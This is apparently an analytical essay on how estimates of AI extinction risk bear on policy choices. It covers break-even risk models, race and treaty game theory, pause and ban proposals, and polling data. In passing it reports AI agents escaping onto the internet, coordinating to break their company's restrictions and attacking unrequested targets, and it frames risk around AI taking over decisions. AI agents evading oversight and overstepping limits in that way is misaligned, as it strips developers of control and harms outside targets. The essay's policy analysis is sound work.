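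### Two people with the same p(doom)

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into stages. They ask how likely it is that AI will:

- become able to do every economically valuable task better than people (p₁);
- take over the world's main decisions, if it can (p₂);
- have goals that conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over (p₃);
- start with good goals but go wrong later, when nobody can correct it (p₄).

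This gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who answers 50% to each question has a p(doom) of 19%. Someone who is sure that the AI will arrive, thinks a takeover 80% likely, and puts each of the last two probabilities at 10% has a p(doom) of 15%. But they expect very different benefits, because in this model growth explodes only if AI takes over and remains on humanity's side, which has a probability of 6% for the first person and 65% for the second. The second person therefore has much more reason to build superintelligence, although the two p(doom) estimates are nearly the same.

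Growiec and Prettner then calculate how high p₃ could be before a planner acting for humanity would rather do without the technology. If growth is 30% a year after a takeover and the discount rate is 3%, the threshold is 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2. These calculations don't include any gain in life expectancy.

The two lowest figures depend on a questionable assumption. In the model, life at subsistence level is no better than death, and the results are consistent with people starting out consuming about 47,000 times that level. That number looks more like an income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from getting richer, so they would accept almost no risk. If people today consume 100 times the subsistence level, the same equations give break-even risks of about 6% and 0.5%, which are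 still low and are closer to Jones's.

### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, extinction destroys far more than the lives of those now alive. Suppose that superintelligence would give the 8 billion people alive today 1,400 years each, and that future people would live for 73 years whether or not anyone built it. If F is the total number of years that future people would live, in trillions, the break-even risk is

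10.88 / (11.2 + F)

The acceptable level of risk depends on how much people alive today would gain from a successful launch of superintelligence, compared with everything a failed launch would destroy.

| Future people, if humanity survives | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| none counted | 97% |
| 100 billion | 59% |
| 1 trillion | 13% |
| 10 trillion | 1.5% |

Thorstad's doubts about large population estimates matter a great deal here, since they could move someone from the last row to the second.

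The table also assumes that superintelligence would not benefit future people. Jones gives an example in which superintelligence doubles the length of every life, present and future, without changing the number of births. That doubles the value of the whole future, so the break-even risk is 50% no matter how many people are still to be born. When he puts more weight on the future in his main model, the break-even risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if it also halves the death rate.

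But these calculations compare launching now with never launching. Future people could also benefit from a superintelligence built later, once it is safer. Bostrom says in a footnote that his earlier work showed even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they lower existential risk.

Suppose all that matters is whether humanity survives to have a safe superintelligence, that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. For a starting AI risk of 20%, the best delay before building superintelligence is 29 years. If only people alive today count, the best delay is 8 months. The difference arises because individual deaths during the wait, however tragic, don't prevent later generations from having a future.

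### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves future people out of his analysis, though Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case for caring about the far future. Bostrom says that he is leaving them for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He worries that policymakers will take the calculations literally. Bostrom's caveats are clear enough, but he ends with practical advice to move quickly towards AGI, and that advice could change if he counted future people.

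Häggström also thinks Bostrom misrepresents what people alive today want. He guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. His stronger point is that many existing people care about future generations. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but he expects such wishes roughly to cancel out. For example, a grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry it for hers. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way. Extinction would defeat it, so even someone who wants only to satisfy the wishes of people alive today has a reason to accept less risk.

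Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies at launch. In his simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 7.8 billion people to extend the lives of 240 million. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the certain killing would at least leave 240 million survivors who could have children.

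Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also object to the lottery because it would treat winners and losers so unequally.

His reply is reasonable, but it means that nobody should quote 97% as the risk humanity ought to accept. The comparison also makes his more detailed models harder to accept, because launching after 9.4 years at a 19% risk corresponds to killing about 1.5 billion of today's 8 billion people. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his own work, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He notes that people who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

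The comparison with surgery also overlooks that a patient consents to her own risk, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company executives to decide instead, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

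On the other hand, nobody has asked people dying now whether they consent to a delay. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch. If a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would break even at a risk of 67%, while a person with 60 years left would break even at 25%. At a risk of 40%, the first should vote to launch and the second against. A majority vote would settle the matter, but the losing side would face a risk or a delay that it had good reason to refuse.

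Finally, researchers could find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Suppose they cut the death rate by 90%, so that people could expect to live for another 400 years. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never would fall only from 97% to 71%, but far fewer people would die during a delay. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's timing model would rise from 8 months to about 24 years.

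Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough of this kind, or even the expectation of one soon, could justify launching superintelligence much later. But he doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths by much, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. The prospect of a breakthrough is therefore a good reason to fund research on ageing now, though it gives less reason to assume that we can wait centuries.

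### At 2%, 20% and 80%

The table below compares launching now with never launching, for people who put the risk of extinction at 2%, 20% or 80%.

| What counts | Break-even risk | At 2% | At 20% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, who would get 1,400 years each | 97% | launch | launch | launch |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 44% | launch | launch | never |
| People alive today, who would get 20 extra years each | 33% | launch | launch | never |
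| Faster growth and half the death rate, with γ at 2 | 29% | launch | launch | never |
| People alive today and 1 trillion future people, whose lives would not change | 13% | launch | never | never |
| Faster growth only, with γ at 2 | 4.9% | launch | never | never |
| People alive today and 10 trillion future people, whose lives would not change | 1.5% | never | never | never |

Someone who puts the probability of doom at 2% should prefer building superintelligence to never building it, unless she expects an enormous future population or thinks the benefits would be small. She still has to decide whether to wait. If research removes 10% of the risk each year and she counts only people alive today, she should want to build it now. If she cares mainly about humanity's survival, and other dangers are as small as in the earlier example, she should want to wait about 7 years.

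At a 20% risk, the answer depends most on values. Someone who wants people alive today to live for centuries should want to launch superintelligence within a year, on the same assumption about research. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should want to wait about 29 years. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring wealth but not longer lives should refuse to launch it until the risk is much lower.

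If the risk is 80%, nearly everyone should oppose launching now. Even someone who counts only people alive today, and expects them to live for 1,400 years, should prefer to wait about 14 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year. She should want to launch immediately only if she also gives distant years full weight and thinks safety research will achieve almost nothing. In that case, more people would die during the wait, and everyone else would still face nearly the same 80% risk.

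## Which policies depend on the estimate and which do not

Very few people will ever decide whether to launch a superintelligence, but many more will decide whether to fund safety research, vote for a testing law or join a campaign for a pause. For some of these more common decisions, it makes little difference whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 80%.

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even a 1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century would make it the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers seem less likely to cause one. The post concludes that whether the figure is 1% or 99% would hardly change anyone's priorities, since researchers would need to try as many approaches as possible in either case. It challenges readers to name a project they would fund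 at 90% but exclude at 10%.

One commenter who works on setting priorities had found the opposite, and would rather have credible estimates than billions of dollars for reducing risk, because the estimates determine budgets and can even determine whether an action does good or harm. A government considering racing to build AGI, for example, has to compare the danger of an accident with the danger that someone else builds it first and misuses it. Another thought that only the order of magnitude matters, but that people don't agree even on that.

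The author replied that lowering the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, makes the future ten times as valuable in expectation. This is true only of the drop from 99% to 90%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The drop from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, which makes the future only a tenth more valuable. Both drops remove nine percentage points of risk, so they save the same number of lives in expectation. The starting estimate still matters because it is usually easier to guess what share of the risk a measure removes than how many percentage points, and halving a 1% risk removes far less than halving a 90% risk.

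The claim is strongest for research funding. In Jones's model, raising the risk from 1% to 10% multiplies the optimal budget by only 2.5, and the list of useful projects might not change. The claim is much weaker for measures that cost a great deal or could make things worse.

### What a measure costs

A measure is worth its cost if

p > cost / (share of the risk removed × value of survival)

where p is the probability of catastrophe without it. Suppose survival is worth $1 quadrillion, the low figure used earlier. If governments spent $5 billion on testing models for dangerous abilities and making companies report incidents, and this removed 1% of the risk, it would break even at a p(doom) of 0.05%. The cheap and costly measures from the earlier example, here a $10 billion research programme and a $10 trillion pause, would break even at 0.02% and 2%.

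These costs and effects are illustrative, but no plausible change to them would make a ten-year pause as easy to justify as a reporting rule. Reporting rules also help with harms far smaller than extinction. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero could still want companies to notice such incidents sooner.

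If the same $10 trillion pause removed a twentieth of the risk instead of half, it would break even at a p(doom) of 20%. Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% could therefore disagree about a pause because one expects researchers to use the time well and the other doesn't.

A pause may also cost lives, if superintelligence would have saved them. The 170,000 people who die each day add up to about 7.8% of the world's population over ten years. Suppose someone counts only people alive today and expects superintelligence to end nearly all deaths. For her, a ten-year pause that halves the risk is worthwhile if

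0.922 × (1 − p/2) > 1 − p

which means a p(doom) above about 14%. A one-year delay that removes a fifth of the risk would break even at about 4%. Bostrom's model gives higher figures, about 37% and 11%, because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year.

### Plans that replace one risk with another

Most precautions reduce the risk whether it starts high or low, but some plans replace it with a different risk. For example, one country might rush to build a superintelligence and use it to stop all the others. If this gave humanity a 30% chance of survival, it would improve the odds only if p(doom) were otherwise above 70%. For someone who puts p(doom) at 90%, the plan triples the chance of survival from 10% to 30% and saves 1.6 billion lives in expectation. For someone at 5%, it cuts the chance of survival from 95% to 30% and loses 5.2 billion lives in expectation.

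Desperate plans are therefore the clearest case in which a precise estimate matters, and they are dangerous even if most people reject them. If any of ten governments could carry out such a plan alone, the most pessimistic of the ten would decide for everyone. Its pessimism might come from better evidence, or just as easily from a mistake.

Enforcing a ban can involve a smaller gamble of the same kind. Suppose that threatening military strikes on illegal data centres would halve the risk from AI but add a 2% risk of a war as bad as extinction. The threat would lower the total risk only if p(doom) were above about 4%. Someone who puts it at 1% could support a treaty and still oppose enforcing it with military threats.

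### When a rival might not stop

Critics of a pause often say that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Whether that makes racing rational depends on the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but also on how much a country would gain by winning.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study chips that could prove to other countries how their owners use them. In their model, two powers have agreed to limit AI development, and each could cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them and winning a race is worth U. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If one side cheats, the other soon notices and a race begins. It ends in catastrophe with probability r, and otherwise the cheater wins with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay if

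U × (1 − r) × q < 1

so the agreement holds when r is above 1 − 1/(U × q).

| Value of winning (U) | Cheater wins half the time | Cheater wins three quarters of the time | Cheater always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 87% | 90% |

For a cheater who always wins, Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U, as in the last column. With the printed threshold, cheating would become less tempting as the prize grew.

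They think a value of 1.5 and a risk of at least 10% are reasonable assumptions. Under those assumptions, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Inspections can keep that chance near 50% by catching cheaters early. With good enough inspections and a modest prize, the agreement would hold even between governments that think AI is safe, because neither wants to risk its position for a roughly even chance of winning.

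Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model makes restraint look somewhat easier than it is, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat were worth 0.5, the threshold in the middle of the top row would rise from 11% to 20%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Each of two countries chooses to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. Under one of their settings, an evenly matched country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Roussel and colleagues fix the risk from racing at 15% and work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a country to prefer pausing. The same equations also give the risk needed for any value of C, if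 the advantage from racing stays the same. Against a rival that pauses, pausing is better if

0.82 × [(1 − r) − r × C] < 0.5

or r > 0.39 / (1 + C).

| Loss from catastrophe (C) | Rival pauses, winner takes all | Rival races, winner takes all | Rival pauses, loser gets 0.3 | Rival races, loser gets 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 47% | 14% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 14% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

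If C is 10 and the winner takes everything, both countries should race if the risk is 2% and pause if it is 20%. At 8%, each should pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so diplomacy could achieve more at 8% than at 2% or 20%. A country that is ahead has less to gain from racing. If it would win 73% of the time when both race or both pause, it should match a rival's pause once the risk reaches 1.9%, while the country behind should do so only once the risk reaches 5.2%.

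Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and government summits since 2023 to argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as harmful. But leaders also have opinions about what the winner would gain. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes that is near the winner-takes-all columns, and persuading him that the risk is 10% rather than 5% might not change his policy.

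A country that stops alone has limited time before its rival catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the American lead over China at around six months. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a follower six months behind would need about twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because the follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader's discoveries and would have fewer left to copy as it caught up.

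Gan also finds that an agreement between the two countries gets harder to keep as a pause goes on. Both keep building data centres during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In his illustrative example, cooperation makes sense for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it means cooperation never makes sense. Making monitoring cheaper may therefore do more to achieve a long pause than persuading people to raise their p(doom).

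### Low estimates that depend on regulation

The models of rivalry require an estimate of the risk of catastrophe if countries race, which most published estimates don't give. Aarne and Petrie point out that the 5% median from the 2023 survey is an average that includes futures in which countries cooperate, so the risk from an unrestrained race is presumably higher. Gan uses a scenario in which the risk is 75% if development proceeds at full speed, but about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

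A person can, like Ines, have a low overall estimate because she expects regulation rather than because she thinks AI poses little danger. Since her estimate depends on regulation, she has a reason to support it. If she thinks the rules will pass without her help, she could reasonably leave the campaigning to others, but that belief is no reason to vote against them.

One forum writer's position shows how hard the two cases can be to tell apart. The writer's rough estimate fell from 5% to about 1% over a couple of years, and the writer now sees AI as a serious problem to study, but not necessarily one that calls for pushing to slow it down in the next two years. Some of the writer's reasons for optimism are unrelated to policy, such as humanity's long record of falsely predicting its own end. Others are that slower progress leaves more time for regulation, that governments are powerful, and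 that a public that dislikes AI will seize on any reason to slow it. To the extent that the estimate fell because other people will probably slow AI down, the lower estimate doesn't show that slowing down is unnecessary.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says that the right choices could make the risks very small. If so, a single p(doom) is a poor guide to policy, because choosing between policies depends on how much each would change the risk.

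### What people are proposing

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from their institute, describes how countries could halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs, tracks chips and restricts some research until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

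The proposal doesn't require readers to share the book's near-certainty. It calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and compares it with the far smaller risks for which the nuclear industry follows strict rules. That comparison supports strict precautions, but a halt lasting decades is justified only if less drastic measures would leave too much of the risk in place. The proposal argues that they would, because a five-year pause might lower the risk substantially but might not be long enough, and defences might fail against weapons that are much easier to use than to stop. It accepts that a halt would give up useful technology and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the powers it gave them.

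The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further in one respect, because its ban is permanent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, and unveiled it on 23 September. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause wouldn't depend on them. Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry object to this.

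Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. Some existing models arguably do that. The broader the definition, the more useful technology the ban would prohibit, and the higher the p(doom) needed to justify it.

Sanders gives no probability. He argues that companies that admit they are losing control of their systems shouldn't be allowed to make them more powerful. Supporters of the bill have different expectations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go "extremely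 right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

A campaigner for a pause in AI development thinks a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is more than enough to justify one, and that differences above 5% rarely affect what to do. She puts the chance of the worst outcomes at about 60%, but her argument doesn't rely on that figure. She compares AI to food safety, where governments regulate how people make sandwiches although most dirty kitchens won't poison anyone, and sees no reason to demand near-certainty of harm before regulating AI. The comparison is a good argument for safety rules at low probabilities, but a weaker one for a pause, because hygiene rules still allow people to sell sandwiches.

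Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, wants to slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

- independent evaluators working inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

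He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also gives two signs of greater danger: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that got loose in July attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. But much of his case for slowing down is that the same delay would now reduce the risk more than it would have in 2023, which could be true even if his p(doom) had stayed the same.

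In November he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute disagrees mainly with the last point, so both sides could accept a p(doom) of 20% and still disagree about whether two extra years would be enough to make AI safe.

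Karpf (2026) makes a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and doubting that the industry should regulate itself. This objection is a reason to let governments decide whatever the level of risk, though two of Amodei's three steps already need their help.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and restricting access won't be enough. They also expect institutions to limit how fast AI changes society. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time but think resilience is the most neglected defence and must become central.

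The case for resilience doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Stronger defences against cyberattacks or pandemics would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But someone who expects a superintelligence to overpower any defence would think resilience reduces the risk of extinction very little, and would also want a halt to AI development.

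### Measures at five estimates

The table below shows whether each measure is better than doing nothing. "Values decide" means that reasonable people with the same p(doom) could disagree because they value the outcomes differently.

| Measure | Breaks even at | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience to cyberattacks and pandemics | no minimum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
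| Safety research | 0.02% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing and incident reporting | 0.05% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Slowing down by a year | 0.5–4% | no | values decide | yes | yes | yes |
| Pausing for ten years | 2–14% | no | no | values decide | yes | yes |
| Holding back if a rival does too | 0.4–19% | no | values decide | values decide | yes | yes |
| Holding back while a rival races | 1.7–47% | no | no | values decide | yes | yes |
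| Banning superintelligence permanently | 1.5–97% | no | no | values decide | values decide | values decide |
| A gamble with a 30% chance of survival | 70% | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first row assumes that better defences would save at least as much money as they cost by preventing smaller disasters. The lower threshold for slowing down and pausing is for someone who counts only money, if a one-year delay costs $1 trillion. The higher one is for someone who expects superintelligence to end nearly all deaths. The rows about rivals use the winner-takes-all results for catastrophes that are 1 to 100 times as bad as winning is good. The range for a permanent ban comes from the break-even risks for launching superintelligence now rather than never. Anyone who values humanity's survival at much more than $1 quadrillion would support slowing down or pausing at lower estimates than these.

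Someone whose estimate ranges from 0.1% to 90% can decide on the three least burdensome measures without narrowing that range, but would need to narrow it to make much progress on a ten-year pause. Better forecasts would help much less in deciding on a permanent ban, because from 10% to 90% the answer depends on how much people value longer lives and future generations.

If the risk is 90%, the gamble is better than doing nothing, but not necessarily the best choice. A ten-year pause that halved the risk would leave a 55% chance of survival, compared with 30% for the gamble. Even a government that puts the risk at 90% should prefer the pause, unless it is impossible to arrange or would remove less than about 22% of the risk.

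## How estimates of extinction relate to support for regulation or a pause

The break-even figures show which policies someone with a given estimate has reason to support, but people's support for policies is only loosely related to their estimates. Large majorities of Americans favour rules for AI, including many who don't think extinction is likely. Yet most of those who do think it likely don't name AI among their main political concerns.

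### Deserving more without coming first

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied how people connect the probability of extinction with the priority it should have. They surveyed 2,147 people in the US and China in five studies between July 2022 and March 2024. They asked about extinction from any cause, including AI, nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, so the answers are not estimates of p(doom).

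In the first study, 185 Americans estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct in the next 100 years. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 20.1%. They also said how likely extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median threshold was 30%, and about 71% set a threshold above their own estimate. Among 143 people in China, the median estimate was 15%, the median threshold was 40%, and 64% set a threshold above their estimate.

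Someone who would make extinction risk a top priority only at a probability of 30% may still want a great deal done at 5%. About 92% of the Americans surveyed thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The median answers were that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11%. That 11% is more than $10 trillion a year, about as much as the world spends on health care. The 11% answer is better evidence that people want several times the present effort than that they have a specific budget in mind.

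The same 185 people also gave inconsistent answers. Almost 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, but only about 29% gave estimates of the risk that reached the threshold they had set for making it the highest priority. At least a third must therefore have agreed with the statement even though their estimates were below their own thresholds. People can easily agree that governments should prevent everyone's death when the question includes no trade-offs.

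In the 2024 study, Coleman and colleagues had 251 Americans rank eight issues by importance. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, with an average rank of 5.3. Healthcare, poverty, education and homelessness ranked clearly higher, and law and order slightly higher. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. But people disagreed more about extinction's rank than about any other issue's, so some must have put it near the top and others near the bottom.

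An earlier paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), however, found that 183 Americans on average rated funding for work on extinction risk as more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care. They compared extinction with those areas as a group rather than ranking eight issues. People seem to give extinction a lower priority when they have to choose between it and particular problems such as poverty.

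### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon resigned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain" of it. Another 22% saw very little risk or none. 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing its development.

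CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. More adults supported regulation than were concerned about this threat, with 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed.

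Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development. 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. The first option is a kind of pause, and Politico found more support for a pause, at 48%. The difference probably comes partly from the options each poll offered. Someone who mainly wants companies to slow down may choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on as before.

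Opinion was similar in October, when *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry, and King's College London found that a majority want close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development.

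The September warnings can't have created most of this support. In March, 74% of Americans surveyed by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025.

### People who want action without expecting catastrophe

The most useful result would be support for each policy broken down by perceived risk. Even without it, the totals set a minimum for how many people hold a given combination of views. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 25% were unconcerned about human survival and 86% supported safety standards. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% of Americans must be unconcerned and still support the standards, which is at least 44% of the unconcerned group.

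The same reasoning gives these minimums:

| Poll | Combination of views | Smallest possible share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported by Landymore | wants a pause, but is not "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 31% |
| Politico, reported by Landymore | sees at least a moderate chance, but doesn't support a pause | about 19% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | wants to stop or slow down, but is not very concerned about survival | 39% |
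| Quinnipiac University Poll | is unconcerned about survival, but supports safety standards | 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | is very concerned about survival, but doesn't want to stop | 8% |

The actual shares are probably larger, but these figures are enough to show that some people want restrictions on AI without expecting doom, and that some who see a serious danger do not want to halt it.

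People have other reasons to support regulation, so these poll results do not show that the public accepts the argument for guarding against small probabilities. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he was most concerned about job losses, including his own. He could want AI to slow down even if he thought there was no chance of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI doing so.

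The wording of the policy questions also makes regulation seem to have few drawbacks. Quinnipiac mentioned that safety standards might slow AI development, but many respondents would see this as a problem for the companies or even as a benefit. Far fewer chose to stop development, which would mean giving up more. We would expect this if people required a higher risk to justify a greater sacrifice. But when the options range from stopping to speeding up, some people choose a moderate one simply because it sounds reasonable.

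### Asking the same people about risk and policy

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Comparing each person's answers to the two questions shows that 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

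About 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also named AI as one of their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for the whole difference, so in this poll, believing that AI will probably end humanity barely predicted whether a voter would name it as a top issue.

The title's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter might name health care and the cost of living as her top two issues and still support a law requiring safety tests, just as most of Coleman's participants wanted more effort to prevent extinction without making it the top priority. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares such a shift to the reaction when the Supreme Court ended the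 constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Earlier polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

At the Harvard event in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion. Beforehand, 57% put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. But 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So at least 36% of respondents put the risk below 40% and agreed with the statement, which is at least five in six of those who put it below 40%.

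*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does not report whether people with higher estimates agreed more strongly with the statement. Such a relationship would be hard to detect in this audience because hardly anyone disagreed. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters supported the same statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a relationship, using a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support both softer regulation, such as slowing AI development, and stronger regulation, such as banning some kinds of advanced AI. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support both, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were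 less likely to support restrictions. Two people who see the same danger may therefore disagree about a ban because they trust different institutions.

### Why the correlation leaves the cause open

One explanation for the correlation is that people judge the danger first and then choose a policy that suits it. Their policy views could also affect the estimates they report. Someone who already resents AI companies and wants the government to restrain them may tell a pollster that extinction is likely as a forceful way to express disapproval.

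A third factor could also affect both how likely people think extinction is and whether they support a pause or regulation. In one 2023 American poll, women were more likely than men to support both a pause and federal regulation of AI. If women also tend to rate the danger higher, perceived risk and support for a pause would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Researchers can adjust for gender if they recorded it, but they may not have measured other factors, such as a general distrust of new technology.

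Comparing voters by party suggests that perceived risk leaves much of the difference in support for a pause unexplained. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. Support for a pause differed more, at 58% and 44%. If people in both groups who see at least a moderate chance were 40 percentage points more likely than others to want a pause, the 10-point gap in perceived risk would explain only 4 points of the 14-point gap in support.

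Politics may also influence the estimates themselves. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* describes a change among American liberals, who may have learned something about AI or come to see worry about it as part of their politics.

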